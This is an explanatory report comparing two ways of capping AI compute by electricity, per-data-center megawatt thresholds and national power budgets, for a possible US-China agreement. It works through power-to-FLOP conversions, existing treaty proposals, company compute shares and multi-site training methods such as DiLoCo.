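# Limiting AI computing by electricity: a cap on each data center or a cap on the whole country

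## What it means to limit AI computing in megawatts

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips, often tens of thousands at a time, in data centers, which are buildings that supply the chips with power and cooling. Some researchers fear that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, and have proposed that governments agree to limit the computing used to train and run them. Most proposals measure computing by counting arithmetic operations or chips. A government could instead limit electrical power, measured in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts).

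A limit in megawatts can take two forms. A *per-facility threshold* applies to any data center that draws more than a stated amount of power. A *national power budget* caps the combined draw of all AI data centers attributed to one country. For an agreement between the United States and China, the choice depends on how easily each side could get around the rule and how well the other side could check compliance.

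### Why electricity can stand in for computing

A chip computes only while it draws power, and it turns nearly all of that power into heat, which the building must remove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes the typical load of a computing facility as high and continuous, with little difference between day and night. It also treats cutting a known facility's electricity as the enforcer's last resort, because this stops the chips even if every subtler check leaves doubt.

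Limiting megawatts also lets negotiators avoid comparing different chips, because a megawatt is the same quantity in both countries. The United States and China increasingly use different hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. He added that Chinese orders for it were few because China was building "their own chip stack", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty that counted chips would need a conversion rate between American and Chinese models, and a new one with every product generation.

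Megawatts are only a loose proxy for computing. Chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, and newer ones do more, so a fixed number of megawatts yields more computing every few years and favors whichever side has the more efficient chips. A figure in megawatts also depends on whether it includes cooling. From here on, figures refer to *facility power*, meaning all the power a data center draws, including cooling, except where a source measures only the computing equipment.

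### Power, energy and the two rules

Power is the rate at which a facility uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day and about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is a million MWh) in a year.

Power corresponds to the speed of computing hardware, which engineers measure in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. Energy corresponds to the total work of a training run, measured in FLOP, the number of operations from start to finish. A cap in megawatts therefore limits how fast hardware can compute. It makes a large training run slower, and prevents the run only when it would take impractically long, such as twenty years.

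Both rules are easy to state in symbols. Let Pᵢ be the power draw of facility number *i*, and let a country have *n* AI data centers. The per-facility threshold, with a ban on anything larger, requires

Pᵢ ≤ T for every facility *i*.

The national power budget requires

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≤ B.

Suppose the threshold for each facility, T, is 100 MW and the national budget, B, is 1,000 MW. A country with twenty facilities of 80 MW each stays under the threshold at every site, but its total of 1,600 MW exceeds the budget. A country whose only facility uses 600 MW is well within the budget, but that facility is at six times the threshold. Keeping every facility under the threshold guarantees that the country meets the budget only if something else limits it to B/T facilities, which is ten here. The budget alone would keep every facility under the threshold only if B were no larger than T, and then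 the country's whole AI industry could use no more power than a single facility is allowed.

The inequality for T describes a ban, but a law could use the same number for a milder rule, such as a reporting or licensing requirement. A reporting requirement lets an operator build as large as it likes if it declares the site, while under a licensing requirement the limit is whatever the licensing authority will approve. A "100 MW threshold" could mean any of the three, so the consequence of crossing it matters as much as the number. Both formulas also assume each Pᵢ is known exactly, which no meter or declaration can guarantee.

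### From megawatts to computing

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how much computing 10 gigawatts would power, in order to examine whether a company could spread a training run of that size over many sites. Epoch AI based the estimate on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that uses 132 kilowatts (kW). It added 10% for other computing equipment and multiplied the result by 1.35 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 196 kW of facility power per rack. At that rate, 10 gigawatts supports about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips, with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

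The lower rows of the table scale that result down. The last column shows how long hardware of each size would take to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 30% of peak speed, the rate Epoch AI assumes for real training.

| Facility power | Racks | Chips | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 51,000 | 3.7 million | 2 × 10²² | 2 days |
| 100 MW | 510 | 37,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6 months |
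| 1 MW | 5 | 370 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 53 years |

These figures apply to one product at one moment. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia AI chips in service at the end of 2024 also needed about 10 GW, and that their combined peak speed was around 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. GB200 racks using the same power provide five times that speed. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI rates the newer racks on 8-bit arithmetic and the older chips on 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. The rest comes from better hardware, and a country under a fixed power cap could get that improvement by replacing its old chips.

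Many sources count hardware in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match its computing speed. A GB200 chip equals about two and a half H100s, so Epoch AI's figures imply a little under 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten use nearly the same ratio, 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they derive it from the specification of Nvidia's H100 server, which leaves out the building's cooling. With Epoch AI's overheads included, 10,000 actual H100s would need closer to 15 MW. If a treaty didn't specify which of these it meant, parties could disagree by 50% without anyone cheating.

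### What existing proposals count

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, chosen because they describe enforcement or verification in substantial detail. Four set numerical thresholds, none of them in megawatts. These are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft treaty is designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. The other four proposals concentrate on verification and leave the threshold unspecified.

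The table lists the main limits as Koopmanschap and Barten record them. The power figures in brackets are conversions at Epoch AI's rate, or at 1 kW per chip for the H100s. They are rough because they assume GB200 hardware and 8-bit arithmetic.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Hardware speed banned above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
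| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | – | 16 H100s (16 kW) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (5 MW) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (50 kW) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (50 MW) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (500 kW) |

A megawatt rule as strict as these proposals would have to set T far below the size of the sites that companies are now building, and in the strictest case below the power draw of an ordinary office block. When Epoch AI published its study in October 2025, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis already had 350 MW, with a planned expansion to 1.5 GW.

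This literature uses electricity only as evidence. Five of the eight proposals would monitor power consumption to help find hidden facilities, and some would also measure power inside declared facilities to help check what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers because, they argue, chips are closer to the activity that a government wants to regulate and come from a narrow supply chain. Covert data centers may be hard to find, and advances in multi-site training allow several data centers to train one model over a network. Multi-site training is a strong objection to a per-facility threshold but a much weaker one to a national budget. Electricity use is also less closely tied to AI than chips are, which is an objection to both. As Koopmanschap and Barten note,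 a steady 10 MW load could equally belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post by Albert Wenger, comes closest to proposing a national power budget. It calls for a US-China agreement on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each country may build. Wenger, an investor, wrote it before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. He concedes that the limit would be coarse but thinks it would still cause a significant delay, because the next step in the race, AI systems that improve themselves, depends on massive additions of capacity. He proposes that countries declare their gigawatt-scale sites, which satellites can see, and admit inspectors.

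Wenger gives no number. A cap on additions also differs from B, and the difference would matter in negotiations. If a country's AI data centers draw S today and it may add A, its ceiling is S + A. If both countries may add the same A, the one that starts ahead stays ahead by the same number of gigawatts. A budget set from scratch could give both countries the same B, or budgets in any other ratio they agreed on. A cap on construction also doesn't limit new chips in existing buildings.

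Another part of the two rules, a threshold in megawatts, appears separately in a US Senate bill, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Senator Sanders. The bill would stop the construction of new AI data centers, and a facility could count as one under either of two tests. The first includes a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, while the second, use for AI "at scale", has no size threshold. The 20 MW threshold does not limit how much power an existing site may draw.

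A national cap also has a precedent, though it was measured in chip performance rather than megawatts. In January 2025 the US government issued an export rule, since rescinded, that capped the advanced chips that each of a large group of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains, the rule counted chips in total processing performance, a measure of chip speed weighted by number format. Each country's cap was 790 million units, or about 50,000 H100s. Because the cap applied to imports, exporters could count the chips at the point of sale, which would not work for a cap on electricity use.

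The most detailed recent plan for a US-China slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also sets its limits in computing power. Under its chip rules, as Scott Alexander summarizes them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), factories, buyers and data centers would register and submit to inspection, and all companies would operate under one compute ceiling set by an international consortium. For regulation inside the United States, the group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers several options, none of which limits the amount of hardware. The government could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, or limit the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. It could also make AI companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for openly published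 safety research. The group's best guess at the ideal is a limit on the risk each company may take, as estimated by outside assessors, but it warns that this would need more preparation and might be hard to run well.

None of these proposals sets out either rule in full, with a limit in megawatts, a method of counting them, and a consequence for exceeding the limit. Any comparison of the two rules therefore has to rely on related proposals like these, engineering studies, and older caps from other fields.

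### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China are discussing AI, but so far not its size. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI) and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both announcements, and neither quoted passage contains a limit on computing or electricity. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the next round to cover the incident channel and an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

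Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account mentions a cap on data centers. Trump ruled out any such limit on the same trip, telling the Asia-Pacific summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

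Some in Washington want the talks to stay that modest. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports the dialogue but warns against letting it drift toward enforceable limits, arguing that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by tonnage, as an agreement that also began with talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

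## What each rule limits: the largest cluster or the national total

A government should limit the size of each data center if the danger in AI comes from a few enormous training runs. If the danger also comes from the number of AI systems running and the amount of research that companies do, the national total matters more than the size of any one site.

Measurement alone cannot show which of these views is right. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the risk. A limit in megawatts would need the same justification.

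### The case for limiting each site

The argument for a per-facility threshold has three steps.

1. The most dangerous models come from the largest training runs.
2. A run of that size needs one large cluster, meaning a group of chips linked closely enough to work as a single machine.
3. A cap on the power of each site therefore caps the size of training runs, and with it the danger.

Several treaty proposals limit the operations in a training run because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. However, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less computing in its final training run, the run that produces the released model, than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. Developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regulator who measured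 only the final runs would have seen computing fall and missed the growth in research spending.

Defenders of a threshold can answer that this dip was temporary. Epoch AI attributed it partly to market pressure on OpenAI to release quickly, and expected GPT-6 to take more computing than GPT-4.5. Defenders can also argue that experiments are useful mainly when a company applies the results in a large run, so banning large runs would remove much of the reason for the experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said on a podcast that a company first makes sure its methods are right and only then does "the large compute spend on the run".

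That answer is only partly convincing, because researchers also use experiments to find ways to get more out of a given amount of computing. If research continues, the best model that a 100 MW site can train will improve every year while T stays the same.

The claim that large training runs need large clusters is even weaker. Epoch AI calls it conventional wisdom and thinks it is wrong, at least for companies willing to pay for fast links between sites. Some kinds of training hardly need such links. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset, and the chips must keep combining their results. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Separate sites can run those attempts, and can also generate artificial training data, without exchanging much data. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in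 a future 10 GW cluster to go to such work.

Companies prefer large campuses, which are simpler to run and leave room for training methods that need heavy communication. The data center developer Crusoe says it designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW. But large sites are legal today. A threshold would give companies a new reason to split their computing across smaller sites, so their current building plans are poor evidence of what they would do under one.

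### How large a run a 100 MW site could complete

Even if every run had to stay on one site, a cap on power would not fix the size of the run. The computing in a training run is the product of three quantities:

computing = peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the hardware achieves in practice. At 30% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, Epoch AI's 10 GW cluster would complete about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A 100 MW site has one hundredth of the speed, so it completes one hundredth of the work:

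2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is roughly the size of the run that produced xAI's Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in autumn 2025. A 100 MW threshold would therefore have permitted that run, provided xAI used current chips. To prevent another run of that size, negotiators would need a lower threshold.

They would also need to account for how long a training run lasts. If the same site trains the same model for a full year, it completes about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times as much. That is almost double the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold for the ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, even though the site never draws more than 100 MW. Reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take the site 27 years, which in practice rules out such a run.

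Operators do have a reason to limit the length of a run, because it keeps the chips and methods it started with while competitors who start later can use better ones. Suppose that progress in chips and methods doubles what a megawatt can achieve every year, and that a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of 2ᴸ, so its result is proportional to L × 2⁻ᴸ. The best length is then 1/ln 2 years, or about 17 months. If progress were fourfold every year, it would be just under 9 months. These rates are only illustrations, but slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile, so an agreement that slowed progress would also raise the practical ceiling on what a 100 MW site could train.

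A limit on energy would account for how long a site runs. A site that draws 100 MW for 100 days uses 0.24 TWh, and a treaty could allow that much per training run. Inspectors would then have to know where one run ends and the next begins, which is hard because a company can keep training last year's model, and electricity readings don't show whether a run is new or continued.

The amount of computing a power cap allows also depends on utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates training costs by assuming 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and considerably less for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilization, 100 days at 100 MW would yield about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because its utilization is lower, reinforcement learning uses more of a power allowance per operation, so a limit in megawatts restricts it more, relative to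 pretraining, than a limit in FLOP does.

### The case for limiting the national total

The argument for a national power budget also has three steps.

1. The danger grows with the number of AI systems in operation and the number of experiments companies do, as well as with the size of the largest run.
2. Both numbers depend on a country's total computing, wherever it is.
3. Only a limit on the total can therefore restrain them.

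AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that over 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. It also reported that, by its own measurement, its model Claude led 26% of its research and development (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Agents like these can run at many modest sites as well as at one large one, so a cap on each data center does little to limit their number.

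Companies' spending also suggests that final training runs use a small part of their computing. The table gives shares of spending on computing.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving users | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | more than half | less than half | 9.6% of R&D |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 52% | at most 44% | – |
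| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% | – |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | – | – | 22.6% of R&D |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | – | – | 12.3% of R&D |

Denain and Wu estimated the shares for final runs. They could include MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, because both disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest of the research money went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The figures for Anthropic are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, based on the company's prospectus. The serving figure includes only paying customers; free use of Claude accounts for up to another 7% in 2026. The OpenAI split between research and serving is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

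Judging by OpenAI's accounts, research may have used somewhat more than half of the company's computing in 2025. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that $10.59 billion of its $19.18 billion in research and development costs went to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing, while its entire cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. Neither the Microsoft payments nor the cost of revenue was purely for computing. None of these sources separates pretraining, which most needs a large cluster, from reinforcement learning, which spreads easily across clusters, so the balance between the two remains unknown.

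If we multiply the lowest shares in the table together, and then the highest, final training runs come to between 5% and 15% of all the computing that AI companies pay for. This estimate combines figures from different companies and years, and Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

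A small share of a year's computing can need a very large cluster. A tenth of a company's annual research computing could be a tenth of its chips running all year, or all of them running for five weeks. Running all of them would exceed a per-facility threshold if they were on one site, but running a tenth might not. Spending data can't show which pattern a company follows.

### What a national total fails to restrain

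A budget restricts useful services as much as dangerous research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest instead controlling what companies use their computing for. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the shares for auditors to check. In their illustration, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also lists the allocation of computing as one of three measures it wants to make public.

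Dean and Larsen concede that it is hard to define exactly what counts as work on capabilities. Companies can train new models on their conversations with customers, for example, so even serving users can contribute to research. They also consider their basic method too easy to cheat, though they think stronger audits could bring the error down to about 6%. Those audits would require records of who ran which job and on what data, which a rival government might refuse to share. Inspectors would need much less information to enforce a budget in megawatts, because they wouldn't have to know what the chips are doing.

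The drawback of not inspecting what data centers run is that each country decides what to cut. Suppose a country uses 5 GW and puts two thirds of it, or 3.3 GW, into research, the same share as Anthropic in early 2026. Under a budget of 4 GW, it could keep all of its research and cut everything else from 1.7 GW to 0.7 GW. Only a budget below 3.3 GW would force it to cut research. Companies would resist cutting services so deeply, since customers pay for much of the research, but a government that believed it was in a race might order the cuts.

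The number of agents that a fixed amount of computing can support also changes. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If that continued, a country that wanted to hold agent work steady would have to cut its total computing by more than 40% a year. A budget in megawatts would have to shrink even faster, because new chips also compute more per watt. Negotiators could schedule the reductions in advance, but they would have to guess the rate of progress years ahead. The same improvements would weaken a per-facility threshold, so they are a reason to revise either limit often rather than to prefer one of them.

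Another weakness of the claim that only a national cap can restrain AI is that such a cap does not limit how much of a country's computing goes into one training run. The comparison below shows how large that run could be.

### Three countries that each use 5 GW

Imagine three countries whose AI data centers each draw 5 GW in total. The first has all of it on one site, the second has 50 sites of 100 MW, and the third has 500 sites of 10 MW. All use the GB200 hardware from the earlier conversion, so each country has about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million. OpenAI's capacity then was 1.9 GW, and it has told investors that it expects to reach about 30 GW by 2030, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*

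The table shows the effects of a ban on sites above 100 MW and a national budget of 4 GW. The training figures assume 30% utilization and a run that stays on one site.

| | One site of 5 GW | 50 sites of 100 MW | 500 sites of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW threshold | breaks it | complies exactly | complies |
| 4 GW budget | exceeds it by 1 GW | exceeds it by 1 GW | exceeds it by 1 GW |
| Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
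| Largest run in a year (FLOP) | 9.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| Runs of the largest size at once | 1 | 50 | 500 |

The threshold separates the one-site country from the other two, while the budget treats all three alike. Someone who worries mainly about the largest runs would consider the country with 500 sites by far the safest, because none of its sites could complete more than about a tenth of Grok 4's training in 100 days. Someone who worries about experiments and agents would see no difference among the three. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents can support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so 4.6 million would support more than a hundred.

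All three could also serve about the same number of people, because a large model needs at most a few racks to answer a query and even a 10 MW site has about 50 racks. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing to serve around a billion users. Half of its computing at the end of that year was a little under 1 GW. At that rate, 5 GW would serve about five billion users if their requests were no more demanding than those of 2025.

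To meet the 4 GW budget, the country with 50 sites could close ten, the country with 500 could close a hundred, and the country with one could shrink it to 4 GW. Each would lose a fifth of its computing capacity for experiments and for serving users, but the one-site country could still complete a run of 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 40 times the size of Grok 4's. To prevent a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, the budget would have to be below 100 MW for the whole country. At 100 MW, a country would have about 93,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2023.

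Under a 100 MW threshold, the one-site country could keep all its hardware by splitting it among 50 sites, as the other country does. Its largest training run would shrink to one-fiftieth of its size only if the new sites could not train one model together.

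## Training one model across many smaller sites

Data centers hundreds of kilometers apart can train one model together if the links between them are fast enough. The usual training method needs dedicated, very high-capacity fiber-optic cable, which costs little compared with the data centers. Newer methods need far less capacity, but the published tests used models much smaller than the largest ones.

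### How sites share a training run

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called *parameters*, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a *batch* of text and compute a *gradient*, a list of changes to the parameters that would improve the model's predictions on that batch.

The simplest way to train a model across several sites is *data parallelism*, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. Each training step then has four parts.

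1. Each site receives a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. The site processes its share and computes a gradient.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them into one.
4. Each site updates its copy of the model with the combined gradient. The copies are then identical again, and the next step begins.

A single large site would compute the same combined gradient from the same batch, so this way of splitting the work does not make the model worse. It can make training slower, because the sites may have to wait for the exchange to finish:

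exchange time = signal delay + data volume ÷ bandwidth

The signal delay is mostly the time light takes to travel through the fiber, about 5 microseconds per kilometer. The data volume depends on the model's size, because the gradient contains one number for every parameter. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second.

The sites have to spend much less time exchanging gradients than computing them. If they compute for 5 seconds and then wait 0.25 seconds for the exchange, the run takes 5% longer. That is the worst case, because engineers can start sending the first parts of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest.

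An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for sending a large model's gradients between sites during training. Epoch AI calculated that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second could transmit gradients in under a second only for models of up to 560 million parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion. Companies that want to train across distant data centers therefore lay dedicated fiber between them.

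### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

The Epoch AI study used earlier to convert megawatts to computing also includes a design for such a network. Epoch AI looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle much of the time, and chose 23 with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. The design places a data center beside each plant and connects the data centers with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available, but thinks they suggest that companies could find that much power in the same areas.

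The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion *tokens* (words or fragments of words). The run takes 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed that the run was all pretraining because that is the hardest kind of training to split across sites.

Epoch AI needed the batch size to calculate the computing time per step. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments to estimate this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for a run of this length. At that batch size, the run needs about 1.8 million steps, and each can last about 4.8 seconds.

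The exchange has to carry 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Epoch AI gave each link in the ring a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second:

24 ms + 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 220 ms

Each exchange takes 220 ms, which is below Epoch AI's target of 250 ms, so the exchanges add at most five days to the 100-day run. Most of that time is spent transmitting the data rather than covering the distance between sites, so the ring could be more than twice as long, about 11,500 km, before an exchange took 250 ms. Sites under a threshold would therefore not need to be close together.

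Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction, or less than 0.2% if the chips are included.

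The batch size is the weakest part of the calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of what Epoch AI assumes. If batches could not be larger, each step would last less than 300 ms, and an exchange of 220 ms would make the run almost 80% longer. Faster links could recover some of that time, but the signal delay would remain.

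### How small the sites can be

A ban on sites above a power threshold would determine how many sites a 10 GW training run needs. The table applies Epoch AI's figures to three thresholds. The fiber length stays at 4,800 km, and the cost of switches rises in proportion to the number of sites. The third column shows the combined capacity of all the network ports on a site's racks.

| Threshold (T) | Sites for 10 GW | Port capacity per site (petabits per second) | Network cost | Share of construction cost |
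|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW | 13 | 118 | $360 million | 0.4% |
| 300 MW | 34 | 44 | $470 million | 0.5% |
| 100 MW | 100 | 15 | $810 million | 0.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 800 MW to 100 MW more than doubles the cost of the network, but the network still costs less than 1% of what construction does. If a hundred sites needed twice as much fiber, the total would be about $1.1 billion.

Port capacity sets a lower limit on the size of a site. According to Epoch AI, each rack can send and receive 28.8 terabits per second (a terabit is a thousand gigabits). A site in the ring needs two links of 6 petabits per second, one to each neighbor, so it needs the ports of about 417 racks. At 196 kW per rack, that is 82 MW. The design can still meet its 250 ms target with links as slow as about 5.1 petabits per second, which lowers the minimum to about 70 MW per site.

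Using smaller sites would slow the run but not prevent it. With a 20 MW threshold, as in the Senate bill described earlier, a 10 GW run would need 500 sites, and each site's ports could support two links of about 1.5 petabits per second. Each exchange between sites would take roughly 0.8 seconds, which would lengthen a 100-day run to about 117 days.

That estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it uses every port for links to other sites and leaves none for connecting the buildings within a site. It is pessimistic in another because, as Epoch AI notes, other equipment could combine the gradients, which would halve the demand on the racks' ports and lower the limit from 70 MW to about 35 MW. Epoch AI also says that a network of more than a thousand sites would need different methods.

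The limit is lower for smaller runs, because they train smaller models and have slightly more time per step. For the country with a single 5 GW site, Epoch AI's assumptions imply that a 100-day run on all of its hardware would need about 3.6 petabits per second per link, which sites of about 50 MW could supply. If a 100 MW threshold forced the country to split its hardware among 50 sites, it could still complete a run of 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in at most about 105 days instead of 100.

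To carry out its largest training runs under a 100 MW threshold, the country would therefore have to build new sites and a fiber network, which might take years. Once they were ready, the threshold would hardly restrict training, whereas it would cut the largest run to one-fiftieth of its size if every site had to train alone. Splitting a run across sites gives no such advantage under a national power budget, which limits total power use.

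### Training with less communication

Sites without such fast links can use *low-communication training*, in which they exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the shared model for many steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and use the result to update the shared model.

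Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the formula. Let θ be the shared model at the start of a round, let M be the number of sites, and let θₘ be the copy at site *m* after H steps of training alone. The average movement is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

The method then updates θ using Δ in place of a gradient. Because the sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, the total traffic between them falls by a factor of H.

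Unlike ordinary data parallelism, this method produces a different model than a single site would. The copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging their changes may give a worse update than a gradient from the whole batch. In the original experiments, the sites trained separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

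Google's researchers have since improved the method twice. In the original version, the sites send the whole model at once, so the link must be fast even though it is idle most of the time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A coordinating program combines the fragments that have arrived and leaves out any site that is slow or has failed, and that site can rejoin later.

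In a simulation with eight data centers and a model of 5 billion parameters, Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second, and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3. Compressing the updates from 16 bits per number to 4 reduced Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement to 0.84.

For Epoch AI's model of 72 trillion parameters, the method would send one of 24 fragments during each step, or about 48 terabits every 5 seconds. Each link would need about 10 terabits per second instead of 6 petabits, a reduction of about 600-fold, and the ports of a single rack could supply both links. The size of a site would no longer depend on its ports, although each site would still need enough memory for a copy of the model. But the largest model in the researchers' tests had 12 billion parameters, one six-thousandth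 as many, and the method may not work as well at the larger size.

The test with 12 billion parameters used eight groups of chips in real data centers in different parts of the United States, and training ran about as fast as it did with all eight groups in one place. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) says the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. He also says training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In the technical paper, the researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth for it.

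### What low-communication training costs in quality

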